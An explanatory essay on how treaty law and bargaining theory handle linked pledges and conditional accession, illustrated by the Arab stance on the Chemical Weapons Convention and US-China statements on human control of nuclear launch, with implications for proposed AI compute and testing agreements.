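# Linked pledges and conditional accession in agreements that restrict dangerous technologies

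## How states join treaties and attach conditions

A linked pledge is a commitment that a state makes or keeps only if another commitment, its own or other states', is in place. Under conditional accession, a state joins a treaty only once a stated condition holds. Governments have used both in agreements on poison gas, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, often because they thought a narrow prohibition (a ban on one weapon or practice that leaves related ones untouched) was not worth accepting on its own. Proposals to restrict advanced AI raise the same choice. States could cap the computing power that developers use to train models and stop there, or they could tie the cap to model evaluations and safety testing.

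What a state can make conditional, and how firmly, depends on the steps by which it joins a treaty. Most of the general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980.

### From signature to entry into force

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The agreement can consist of one document or several related ones, and its title does not matter.

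After negotiators adopt a text, states sign it. In most modern treaties with many members, signing shows that a government intends to continue the process but does not bind the state. The state consents to be bound later, through ratification (Article 14 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). Ratification here means a formal act toward the other states, not the parliamentary vote that the word describes in everyday speech. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for people who draft treaties, the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed, perhaps because the period for signing has closed, can join by accession (Article 15), a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

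A state's ratification or accession doesn't count until the state delivers a document, called its instrument of ratification or accession. Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it usually deposits this with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties and treats the date of deposit as the date of ratification or accession. A government whose parliament has already voted in favour can therefore hold its instrument back until a rival is ready to deposit one too.

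A treaty may not bind a state until some time after the state deposits its instrument. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiators decide when a treaty enters into force. If they don't specify, every state that negotiated it must consent first. This default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve that drafters set a minimum number of instruments instead. The 2003 tobacco control convention, for example, required 40 instruments and then a ninety-day wait. A state that has deposited its instrument is a "contracting state" and becomes a "party" only when the treaty takes effect for it.

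Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It does not yet have to obey the treaty itself, so a state that has signed a ban on a weapon does not have to destroy its stocks. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States and Israel did when they notified the UN that they would not become parties to the statute of the International Criminal Court. A state that has already consented to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, but only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The convention does not define undue delay, so it is debatable whether the duty still applies when a treaty has gone decades without entering into force.

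### Reservations, declarations and breach

When joining a treaty, a state may also make a reservation, which is a statement, under any name, that seeks to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions as they apply to that state. Article 19 permits a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, but under Article 20 a state that stays silent for twelve months has generally accepted the reservation. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each accepted it only because all the others would apply the whole text, every party must accept the reservation.

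If state A reserves the right to do something that a treaty forbids, Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives state B the same freedom toward A, while B and a third party, C, still owe each other the full obligation. A can withdraw its reservation at any time without the other parties' consent, unless the treaty provides otherwise (Article 22). Reservations must be in writing, and a state that makes one when signing must confirm it when it ratifies (Article 23).

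A state uses an interpretive declaration to specify what it takes a provision to mean, without asking for different treatment. Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties do not cover such statements. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, addressed them in its *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011, available from the Centre for International Law). The guidelines classify a statement by the legal effect the state intends, whatever the state calls it. If a state joins only on condition that a clause has a particular meaning, it has made a conditional interpretive declaration, and the rules on reservations apply. Where a treaty bans reservations and a state attaches a statement that might be one, the UN Secretary-General may ask for a clarification. A state that formally replies that the statement is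 not a reservation cannot later rely on it as one.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach by one state can release another from its obligations. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If a treaty has two parties, a material breach by one lets the other terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If it has more, the other parties can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty toward the violator. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations toward every party, but only if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Arms limits are the obvious candidates, since one violator can endanger every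 party that has disarmed. Article 60 does not allow the suspension of provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend or terminate a treaty must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object.

Article 60 applies only within the treaty that was breached. Suppose two states cap training compute in one treaty and require model testing in another, unrelated one. If the first state stops testing, the second cannot rely on Article 60 to exceed the cap. It could if both obligations were in one treaty and the testing duty was essential to that treaty's purpose. States that want a breach of one obligation to justify suspending the other therefore have to put both in one treaty or write the link into the texts.

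### Where a condition can sit

There are five places for such a connection, and they differ mainly in who controls whether the condition is met.

The loosest is a policy that a government announces before it joins. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and its officials have insisted, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Israel also facing questions about chemical weapons*, that it will ratify only after others in the region do. Those neighbours control the facts, but the government that set the condition is the only judge of whether they have satisfied it. It can also drop the condition or add to it, because no legal instrument contains it. (Existing members sometimes impose conditions on a newcomer, as the council of the 1992 sugar agreement could. That is the reverse of conditional accession.)

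A condition stated in a reservation has legal force. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. When they joined it, a number of states declared that it would cease to bind them if their enemies, or their enemies' allies, failed to respect it, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013). A violation triggers these reciprocity reservations, but during a war the reserving state itself judges whether a violation has occurred.

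A treaty's entry-into-force clause can also contain a condition, which delays the treaty for everyone until it is met. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the Food Aid Convention of 1999 could not take effect unless a separate treaty on the grain trade was in force. Willing states can make up for unwilling ones if a treaty requires only a certain number of ratifications, but when it names the states that must ratify, each of them has a veto. Any of them can then become a holdout, a state whose refusal stops the agreement from taking effect or from working.

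Bundling builds the condition into the agreement itself, as a package that states must accept whole. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the agreements together, including those on investment and intellectual property (Conconi 2018, *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*). Drafters choose what goes into the package, and states that join later can only accept or reject it. The default rules of the Vienna Convention also favour packages. A state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree (Article 17), and a right to withdraw normally covers the whole treaty (Article 44). Negotiators can relax these defaults, as in the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, which a state may join by accepting any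 two of its protocols. They can also go further by splitting, which takes one obligation out of the package so that states can agree on it alone.

The last place to put a condition is in a promise to negotiate a second agreement later. In the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the parties undertook to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. No state can fulfil such a condition alone, and any state whose agreement is necessary can leave it unfulfilled for years without clearly breaking a rule. For AI, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a version in which the parties do not fully control the second step. The limits would run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start of that period, would specify when developers could safely go further. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

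### Threats, payments and reciprocity

People also use the word "linkage" for things that are not linked pledges, especially threats. A state that refuses a linked pledge merely goes without the other side's commitment, whereas a state that refuses to give in to a threat ends up worse off than it was before anyone raised the subject. The European Union's trade preferences for developing countries, which Conconi describes, contain both. A country can gain extra preferences by ratifying a set of conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accepting monitoring. It can also lose its existing preferences for violating conventions on forced labour.

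The test depends on agreement about the starting point, and states may not agree. Between 1969 and 1972 President Nixon obtained limits on Japanese textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, treats this as a strong state forcing a weaker one into an unpalatable deal. Yet in his model a refusal only preserves the status quo, and no player finishes worse off. By that standard Nixon made an offer, but a Japanese government that thought Okinawa's return was already due could reasonably have called it a threat. Nixon's motive was not unusual. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, judged that most of the highly publicised linkage proposals of their time came from countries trying to carry their bargaining or veto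 power from one subject into others. The legal test is much cruder. Under Article 52 a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter, and the article does not mention economic pressure.

A cash side payment buys agreement without committing the payer to anything beyond paying. When Brazil objected to American cotton subsidies, the United States agreed to pay it $147 million a year and went on subsidising its farmers. A linked pledge would have required the United States to change some policy that Brazil cared about. Money could in principle settle many disputes where states have nothing else to trade, but Conconi observes that governments rarely use direct cash payments. This is part of the appeal of issue linkage, in which negotiators take two or more subjects together so that states can trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

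Under plain reciprocity, each side performs an obligation because the other side performs the same one, as when two states each agree to scrap a hundred missiles of the same type. A linked pledge adds a further commitment that could have existed on its own, such as inspections or a limit on a different weapon. States often use the same legal devices for both, so the two are easy to confuse. The Geneva Protocol reservations, for example, rest on reciprocity alone, since the condition is that the enemy respects the same ban. If one state cheats under plain reciprocity, the injured state's natural response is to stop performing the obligation that the other side broke, while under a linked pledge it can withhold something else, which may hurt the cheat more or may end an arrangement that was working.

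A linked pledge can be legally binding or only political, depending on whether the states meant international law to govern it. A president can make a political promise of restraint on condition that a rival promises the same, and both may keep their word for years. But such a pledge has no instrument to deposit, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention imposes no duty while the states wait, and Article 60 provides no remedy if one of them stops. Making a pledge legally binding does not guarantee that it can be enforced, either. Conconi reports a count by Horn and colleagues, who compared 14 EU trade agreements with 14 US ones. The EU agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the WTO's mandate, but many of the obligations in those provisions were not legally enforceable. Finke expects enforcement to be a problem for AI agreements too, because unless the parties can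 shut down one another's AI infrastructure, the main deterrent to a great power breaking a signed agreement would be the damage to its reputation.

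## Why a state refuses a ban it could accept

Governments sometimes stay out of a ban they say they support. When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, most Arab states did not sign, although diplomats told The Independent that many of them privately backed it. They objected to joining while Israel remained outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

A state may refuse a ban it could accept for four reasons. The ban may remove the state's own weapon but leave its rival's. Signing may use up bargaining power that the state needs on another issue. A narrow ban may make whatever it leaves out look acceptable. Finally, the state may doubt that the other side will comply. These reasons often occur together, but they need different remedies. Better inspections, for example, can reassure a state that fears cheating, but they do not help one that would lose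 its only counterweight to a stronger rival.

### A bargain over two obligations

Suppose two states are discussing two obligations. Obligation A, say a ban on one type of weapon, is worth +5 to state 1 and −3 to state 2. Obligation B, a ban on another type, is worth −2 to state 1 and +4 to state 2. Each value is how much better or worse off the state would be than with no agreement, so a state refuses any package whose total value to it is negative.

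| Package | State 1 | State 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +5 | −3 | State 2 refuses |
| B alone | −2 | +4 | State 1 refuses |
| A and B | +3 | +1 | Both accept |
| A, B and C | +4 | −2 | State 2 refuses |

The two states would not agree to either obligation alone, but both gain from accepting the two together. The idea comes from Tollison and Willett, who based their account of issue linkage on the economic theory of exchange, in which two people who value goods differently both gain by swapping them.

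The bargain can fail if the states take the obligations one at a time. Suppose state 2 accepts A first, trusting that B will follow. State 1 then has its gain of 5. Carrying out B would lower its payoff by 2, so it does best by not doing so, which leaves state 2 at −3. State 2 can foresee this, so it refuses to accept A first. State 1 would face the same problem if it accepted B first.

If state 2 thinks that state 1 will follow through with probability p, its expected payoff from going first is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3), which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. State 1 has less to lose and more to gain, so it could accept B first if it thought state 2 was just over 40% likely to follow through. The state that risks least by going first is the natural one to do so, though it may not see why it should.

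State 2's fear also depends on how hard A is to undo. If the numbers are yearly gains and losses, and state 2 can leave A after a year if state 1 has not delivered B, then state 1 must choose between gaining 3 a year with both obligations in force and gaining nothing. State 1 therefore has good reason to deliver, and state 2 risks only one year of losses. A promise to stop testing a weapon can work this way because a state can resume tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to destroy their stockpiles and the factories that made them, which is much harder to reverse.

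Adding obligation C, worth +1 to state 1 and −3 to state 2, brings the bundle's value to +4 for state 1 and −2 for state 2. State 2 therefore refuses all of it, including the pair it would have accepted. State 1 still has a motive to ask for C, because +4 is better than +3. A side payment could rescue the larger bundle but would not make C worth adding, because C cuts the joint gain from 4 to 2. State 1 would have to pay state 2 more than 2, which would leave it with less than 2, compared with the 3 it gets from A and B alone.

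*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) makes this point more generally. Negotiators can add or subtract issues, and adding one can create, widen, shrink or destroy the range of deals that both sides would accept. It can also help the stronger side take more. Sebenius warned that complexity, transaction costs and the need for information may upset such calculations. In the example, each state knows all the numbers, but real governments have to guess their rivals' numbers and have reasons to misstate their own.

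For a long time there was little evidence that linkage helps in practice. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, observed that beyond a few case studies nobody had shown directly and systematically that linking issues makes agreement more likely. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) modelled countries that trade with one another and share pollution. In the model, requiring them to settle several subjects in the same agreement made wide cooperation more viable in some cases and had no effect in others. A linked demand is therefore not a sign of bad faith, but it does not reliably lead to a treaty.

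### Losing a counterweight

Suppose a government keeps one kind of weapon mainly to offset a different kind that its rival holds. If the offset works, joining a treaty that removes the first kind but not the second makes the government less safe, even if every party obeys. In the example, state 2 is in this position when it considers A by itself.

The best objection is that the weapon may be a poor counterweight. Arab governments compared their chemical weapons with Israel's nuclear ones, but MERIP's *Behind the Chemical Weapons Campaign* (1989) rejected the comparison. It argued that armies use gas to panic or paralyse troops who have little protection and little ability to retaliate, and that gas does not deter as nuclear weapons do. If so, a state that gives up gas loses little against a nuclear-armed rival, and it benefits because its other neighbours would have to give up gas too.

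A government may refuse a ban it could accept because it believes the ban would leave it worse off. *Preventing Chemical Warfare and Terrorism* (Mills, 2002), a paper on the Middle East that favours wider membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention, cites regional observers who thought Egypt wanted to keep a chemical option against Israel's assumed nuclear arsenal. If so, even mutual elimination of chemical weapons could look like a net loss to Cairo. Conversely, *Getting Down to the Hard Cases* (Feakes, 2008), a review of the states then outside the convention, notes that some analysts justify Israel's nuclear arsenal by its neighbours' chemical stockpiles.

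### Spending leverage

A state may also refuse to sign because its signature is the only thing it can trade for a second obligation. This assumes that the other side wants the signature, that the state can give it only once, and that nothing else it could offer would persuade the other side to accept the second obligation. If all three hold, a state that signs now loses its only means of getting that obligation. In the example, state 1 values A at 5 and would lose only 2 by accepting B, so state 2 can expect to get B by refusing to sign A until state 1 accepts B.

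If B made state 1 worse off by 6 instead of 2, the pair would leave state 1 at −1, and it would refuse B however long state 2 waited. State 2 would lose nothing by holding out, because A alone would harm it. But if A alone were worth +1 a year to state 2, perhaps because it also restrains a third country, state 2 would lose 1 for every year that it withheld its signature in the hope of B. Withholding a signature for leverage therefore makes sense only if the other side values the signature more than it minds the second concession. A state that overestimates how much the other side values its signature can wait for decades and end up worse off.

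A state can also lose leverage while it waits. A treaty with many members can work without the holdout, and its members may start to penalize outsiders. The holdout then has worse options than it had when it refused.

### What a narrow ban leaves out

A third reason is that a narrow ban may make the weapons it omits harder to restrict. If governments and the public treat the list of banned weapons as a guide to what is legitimate, and pressure for wider limits falls once a narrow ban exists, a state can reasonably refuse a ban that would benefit it directly, because the ban would entrench something worse. Arab leaders took this view at a summit in Baghdad in May 1990, where they called disarmament of a single type of weapon of mass destruction "a selective approach for the region". Similarly, India complained that the 1996 test ban left existing arsenals alone, and China wants to pair human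 control of nuclear weapons with a promise of no first use.

Supporters of a narrow ban can reply that leaving something out of a treaty does not mean approving of it, and that the drafters can say so in the text. A narrow ban may even help with the wider problem by creating inspectors, regular contact and some trust. According to Feakes, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, tried to separate the chemical question from the nuclear one in the Middle East, hoping that progress on the first would build confidence for the second.

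Most Arab states have since joined the convention, and Israel has not joined the NPT, as Arab leaders had feared. But Israel also had not changed its position on the NPT when Arab states were more united in refusing to join the convention, so the region's record does not settle whether their refusal gave them leverage.

### Doubt about the other side

A state may want both obligations and still refuse because it can't be sure that its rival will keep them. This explanation assumes that the rival gains by cheating, that it could hide the cheating for long enough to profit, and that the state could not recover afterwards.

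Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, accept that fear of secret cheating is common but deny that it explains why arms-control agreements are rare. A state's weapons, unlike its resolve, are not inherently hard to observe. If this fear were the only obstacle, the suspected state could open its territory to inspectors, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, so the potential savings are large.

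Coe and Vaynman argue that a state may refuse a ban it could otherwise accept because inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to make cheating unattractive and enough secrecy that the inspecting side isn't tempted to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If it is severe, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the two sides reach no deal even though both would like one.

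Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In a deal without inspections, the first state resists the temptation to arm secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that the other side detects the work if it has not yet succeeded, and k is what the work costs. S is the total gain from the agreement, which the two states lose if it collapses. G is how much better off the cheat would be armed than caught and punished, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts the next period. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

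Suppose δ is so close to 1 that it can be ignored, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of success, the watching state must be able to detect it about 17% of the time. If the chance of success is 20%, the required detection rate rises to about 44%. A technically advanced state therefore needs closer watching than a less advanced one. If the banned item resembles a civilian product, the same spying or satellite coverage detects less of the work, so the required rate is harder to reach.

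When spies and satellites aren't enough to verify a deal, the arming state has to let inspectors in. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections had no military side effects, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of a violation at once and be no worse placed to respond than if it had never made a deal. So doubt that the other side will comply prevents a deal in the model only if inspections also help the inspecting state win a war or an arms race.

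"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring involves a trade-off, because it must reveal enough to verify compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state. The paper tests this on Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq had no banned weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which states could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could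 monitor from outside. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, though that doesn't mean the trade-off caused all of it.

The theory only partly explains a linked demand such as Egypt's. In the model, the two states bargain over a stake that they can divide as they like, so the watching state can always offer the other a larger share in return for its restraint. A linked pledge matters most where there is no such stake and the other state will accept only a particular commitment in return. Coe and Vaynman do add to the two-issue bargain the requirement that the states be able to check both A and B. If inspections for B would expose too much, the linked deal fails even though both columns of the table are positive.

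*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial superintelligence, applies the trade-off to AI. It argues that treaties work best for technologies that are easy to tell apart from their civilian versions and that few other activities rely on. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. This is a reason to look for narrower restrictions that outsiders can check, and it would make a broad bundle harder to agree on.

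States may also refuse a ban early on because they do not yet know what it would be worth. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) asks why states mostly limit technologies that someone already has. Governments keep new technologies secret so that rivals can't copy them, but secrecy also hides how far the rivals have got. By the time the leading state discovers that others are catching up, the technology has usually emerged or is already in use, and the leader is in a competition it can't win. Early control appeals only to an unusually far-sighted leader with reason to think its lead will be short. Canfil supports this with a formal model of learning, two little-known cases (weather-altering weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea) and data on early agreements since 1850.

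In the terms of the example, the leader reads A as −3 when it is +5, because it does not know that its rival is close behind. Adding a second obligation would not correct this mistake, but information might. Canfil returned to the subject in a journal article, *The Opacity Trap* (2026). Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites the article on why states want to stay flexible while they are first adopting a technology, but considers such obstacles real but often overstated. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that keep changing for years. And because companies developed much of the technology, some of the standards and testing practices are already public, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than the details of a classified programme.

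### The Arab position on the Chemical Weapons Convention

The longest-running linked refusal of a weapons ban illustrates most of these reasons. In January 1989, soon after the war in which Iraq used gas against Iran, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons and to speed up talks on a full prohibition. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, pointed out that Israel had nuclear weapons and missiles that could reach Arab cities. Most of the Arab states present argued that nobody should ask them to give up chemical weapons unless Israel agreed to sign the NPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Rebuff Arabs on Nuclear Issue*. The United States replied that the two subjects were unrelated and that linking them would delay a chemical ban indefinitely. The Soviet Union also declined to support the link.

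The conference's Final Declaration, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter Dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France* (1989), calls for an early convention on a "non-discriminatory basis" and, separately, for general and complete disarmament, but does not mention nuclear weapons. The Arab delegations got phrases they could quote later but no binding condition.

In April 1990 Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, made the demand regional by proposing a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with equal commitments and verification for every state. The Arab League formally adopted the link in September 1992. Its resolution, quoted in The Trench's essay *Regional security and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, placed the convention "in the context of" efforts to create the zone and of a positive response from Israel to demands that it join the NPT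 and accept international inspection. When the convention opened for signature, Egypt announced that it would stay out until Israel joined the NPT, and it pressed the other Arab governments to do the same.

Egypt refused to join mainly to gain indirect leverage over Israel. Western governments wanted a universal convention, so by staying out the Arab states could withhold something those governments wanted, though not something Israel wanted. The Trench describes the policy as a tool for getting other states to act on the NPT, and later as something to trade in regional negotiations. For the policy to work, the United States would have had to want Egypt in the convention badly enough to press Israel over its nuclear weapons, and it never did.

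The front began to split on the first day. The Independent's *States sign ban on chemical weapons* reported that Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Tunisia were among the first countries to sign. Nine Arab states had become parties by the end of 1997, and Mills counted thirteen by 2002. The League's resolution had expressed a shared view without forbidding its members to join, and many of them had growing reasons to do so. The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with outsiders, which worried Gulf and North African countries with oil and chemical industries. It also promises help to any member that faces a chemical attack. Jordan, which had never tried to build chemical weapons and had dangerous neighbours, joined in October 1997 after the head of the OPCW explicitly assured it of this help. When Arab leaders met in Amman in March 2001, they repeated their call for Israel to join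 the NPT, but their final statement did not link this to the chemical weapons convention. Libya, one of the policy's firmest supporters, joined the convention in 2004.

Most of the earlier defectors had little to give up, and Libya had already decided to give up its weapons. Syria had a large arsenal. The Forward's *Israel Won't Ratify Chemical Arms Treaty Before Its Neighbors Do, Officials Say* reported in September 2013 that Syrian officials had for years refused to sign unless Israel joined the NPT and opened its reactor at Dimona to inspectors. By then Syria had used chemical weapons in its civil war, and Russia and the United States were negotiating a way to remove them. Syria acceded that year under international pressure, with its condition unmet. The OPCW was still checking Syria's compliance more than a decade later. According to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*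 (2026), it had visited at least two sites in 2025 that Syria might have to declare, and the conflict in the region had put further visits on hold.

Israel's position developed alongside the Arab one and partly because of it. When Israel signed the convention in January 1993, its foreign minister, Shimon Peres, proposed at the ceremony a mutually verifiable regional zone without missiles or chemical and biological weapons. By signing without ratifying, Israel had taken a small first step, as in the example. Key Arab states didn't sign in return, and Feakes reports that this made Israel reluctant to move first again.

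*Israeli Policy on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Steinberg 2000) describes the debate when Israeli ministers reconsidered ratification in 1997. The main argument in favour was the cost of trade restrictions, and Mills gives an estimate of $100–200 million for a possible further ban on trade in the convention's third list of chemicals. Supporters also hoped that ratifying would reduce the pressure on Israel to join the NPT. Opponents expected that pressure to grow, especially if Egypt and Syria ratified too. They also doubted that inspectors could catch cheats such as Iran, and they wanted potential attackers to believe that Israel might respond to a chemical attack with chemical weapons. They feared, too, that hostile states would use the convention's short-notice inspections to gather intelligence on Israel's nuclear sites. This last fear is a clear example of the transparency–security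 trade-off. It also suggests that chemical and nuclear weapons were linked in practice, whatever the diplomats said, since an inspection for one could expose the other.

In September 1997 an Israeli official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Israel would not ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention because the chemical threat from its neighbours was growing. Israel still has not ratified it, and Egypt has not joined either, though the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor continues to urge it to. Egypt now concentrates on the nuclear side of the bargain. In September 2025 it again called for every country in the region to join the NPT (Egypt Today, *Egypt advocates for NPT to include all Middle East countries 'without exception'*, 2025). It also wanted the 2026 NPT review conference to give priority to a 1995 resolution on a Middle East zone (*Statement by Egypt at the Sixth Session of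 the Conference*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute). That conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome.

### Telling a condition from a pretext

A government that never intends to join a ban can still name a condition for joining, because a condition sounds better than a refusal. Outsiders can't read its intentions, but they can check whether the condition is specific and attainable, whether the state is preparing to comply, and whether it joined once the condition was met.

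A single government could satisfy Egypt's condition by its own decision, and South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear bombs, shows that a state can give up such an arsenal. But Israel regards its undeclared nuclear deterrent as a guarantee of its existence, and nobody has come close to changing its mind. Egypt may sincerely want Israel to disarm even though this is unlikely, so the condition is not necessarily a pretext. Still, Egypt risks little by making the promise, because it can expect that nobody will ask it to deliver. Israel's own condition in 2013 was harder to meet, because several hostile governments would have had to change their policies. A spokesman said that Israel would not ratify while states in the region with chemical weapons refused to recognise it and threatened to destroy it.

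The Arab position is usually summarized as a specific condition, that Israel join the NPT, and anyone can check whether it has. The official wording was looser. The 1992 resolution mentioned progress toward a regional zone as well as "a positive response" from Israel, and Egypt's foreign minister told the UN that Arab states would deal with the convention "to the extent that" Israel responded. A government could use such phrases to argue that even Israel's accession to the NPT had not gone far enough. Israel's 1997 statement that it would seek to ratify "subject to regional concerns" set no condition that anyone could check.

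A state's preparations to join reveal more about its willingness, because they take effort. Egypt took an active part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and observers widely expected it to join. In February 1993, weeks after refusing to sign, it proposed talks with Israel on verification, according to UNIDIR's *Shimon Peres calls on Israel's Arab neighbours*. It sent an observer to the convention's annual conference in 2006. Egypt had also ratified the NPT in 1981 without waiting for Israel, giving up its own nuclear option. That may help explain its later refusal, because its signature on the chemical convention was one of the few things it could still withhold.

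Other evidence points the opposite way. Analysts widely assume that Egypt has had chemical weapons, and Egypt has neither confirmed nor renounced them. The Trench lists steps a state could take without joining, such as renouncing chemical warfare in all circumstances, promising not to make or keep the weapons, and publishing an account of past programmes. A government that objected only to the imbalance in treaty membership could take some of these steps and still withhold its signature. Egypt might fairly answer that each step would give up some of its leverage. But a state that was keeping its chemical weapons would give the same answer, so Egypt's continued silence on possession should count somewhat against it.

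The best test of whether a state meant its condition is whether it joined once the condition was met. That test hasn't been possible here, because Israel has never joined the NPT. The states that joined with the condition unmet provide weaker evidence. Syria and the others may still have meant it, as the example shows. State 2 refuses A alone because its payoff would be −3. If an outsider adds trade worth 4, or threatens a penalty of 4 for refusing, state 2 will accept A without B, although it wants B just as much as before. Their joining does show that outside incentives could outweigh the condition, and that for most Arab states modest incentives were enough.

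A common position also makes pretexts harder to spot, because a government that sincerely wanted equal disarmament had the same official reason for staying out as one that wanted to keep its chemical weapons. Iraq, Libya and Syria could all cite the League's resolution while they kept chemical programmes, and The Trench argues that the resolution gave them a safe haven. Syria later used its weapons against its own people, so some of the harm from such refusals fell on civilians who had no part in the bargain.

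An offer to meet the condition would reveal more about a state's motives than further argument. Feakes suggested that Egypt, Israel and Syria could join the convention together in careful, reciprocal stages, and pointed out that Syria had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol in 1968 and Israel in 1969. Syria has since joined the convention alone. If Egypt and Israel joined together, neither would run the risk of going first, which was one of Israel's stated difficulties. But Egypt would not get what it has asked for since 1993, because Israel would still be outside the NPT. If Egypt accepted anyway, that would show that its nuclear condition was negotiable. If it refused, observers would still have to guess whether it was waiting for Israel to join the NPT or wanted to keep its weapons.

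## Human control of nuclear launch and the demand for no first use

The United States has asked China to promise that people, not AI systems, will control any nuclear launch. China has asked the United States to promise no first use, meaning that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. Each government says it already keeps the promise it wants from the other, so neither request would require anything new from the side that made it.

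A promise to keep nuclear launch under human control is narrower than a promise of no first use, because a state could honour it and still strike first. But a no-first-use pledge does not include human control. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, as Yeo and Jeong recount in The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground*. The Soviet Union had adopted a policy of no first use the year before, but that policy would not have prevented a launch, because leaders acting on the false warning would have believed they were retaliating.

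### What each government has promised

In a nuclear launch, sensors pick up signs of an attack, analysts judge whether it is real, staff prepare options, a leader decides, and officers transmit and carry out the order. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), discussion of AI in these systems has centred on early warning, targeting and support for decision makers. Much of this work comes before the leader decides, so it matters whether a promise of human control covers only the decision or also the information behind it. A president who decides in person, but relies on a warning that only software has checked, would keep a promise that covers only the decision but probably break one that also covers the information.

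The wording varies a good deal between governments. Most of the statements below appear in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

| Date | Who made the statement | What stays under human control |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
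| October 2022 | United States | The same actions, for the president's decisions to begin and end nuclear use |
| September 2024 | 63 countries, without China or India | The same actions as in August 2022 |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems", without naming nuclear ones |
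| February 2026 | India | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
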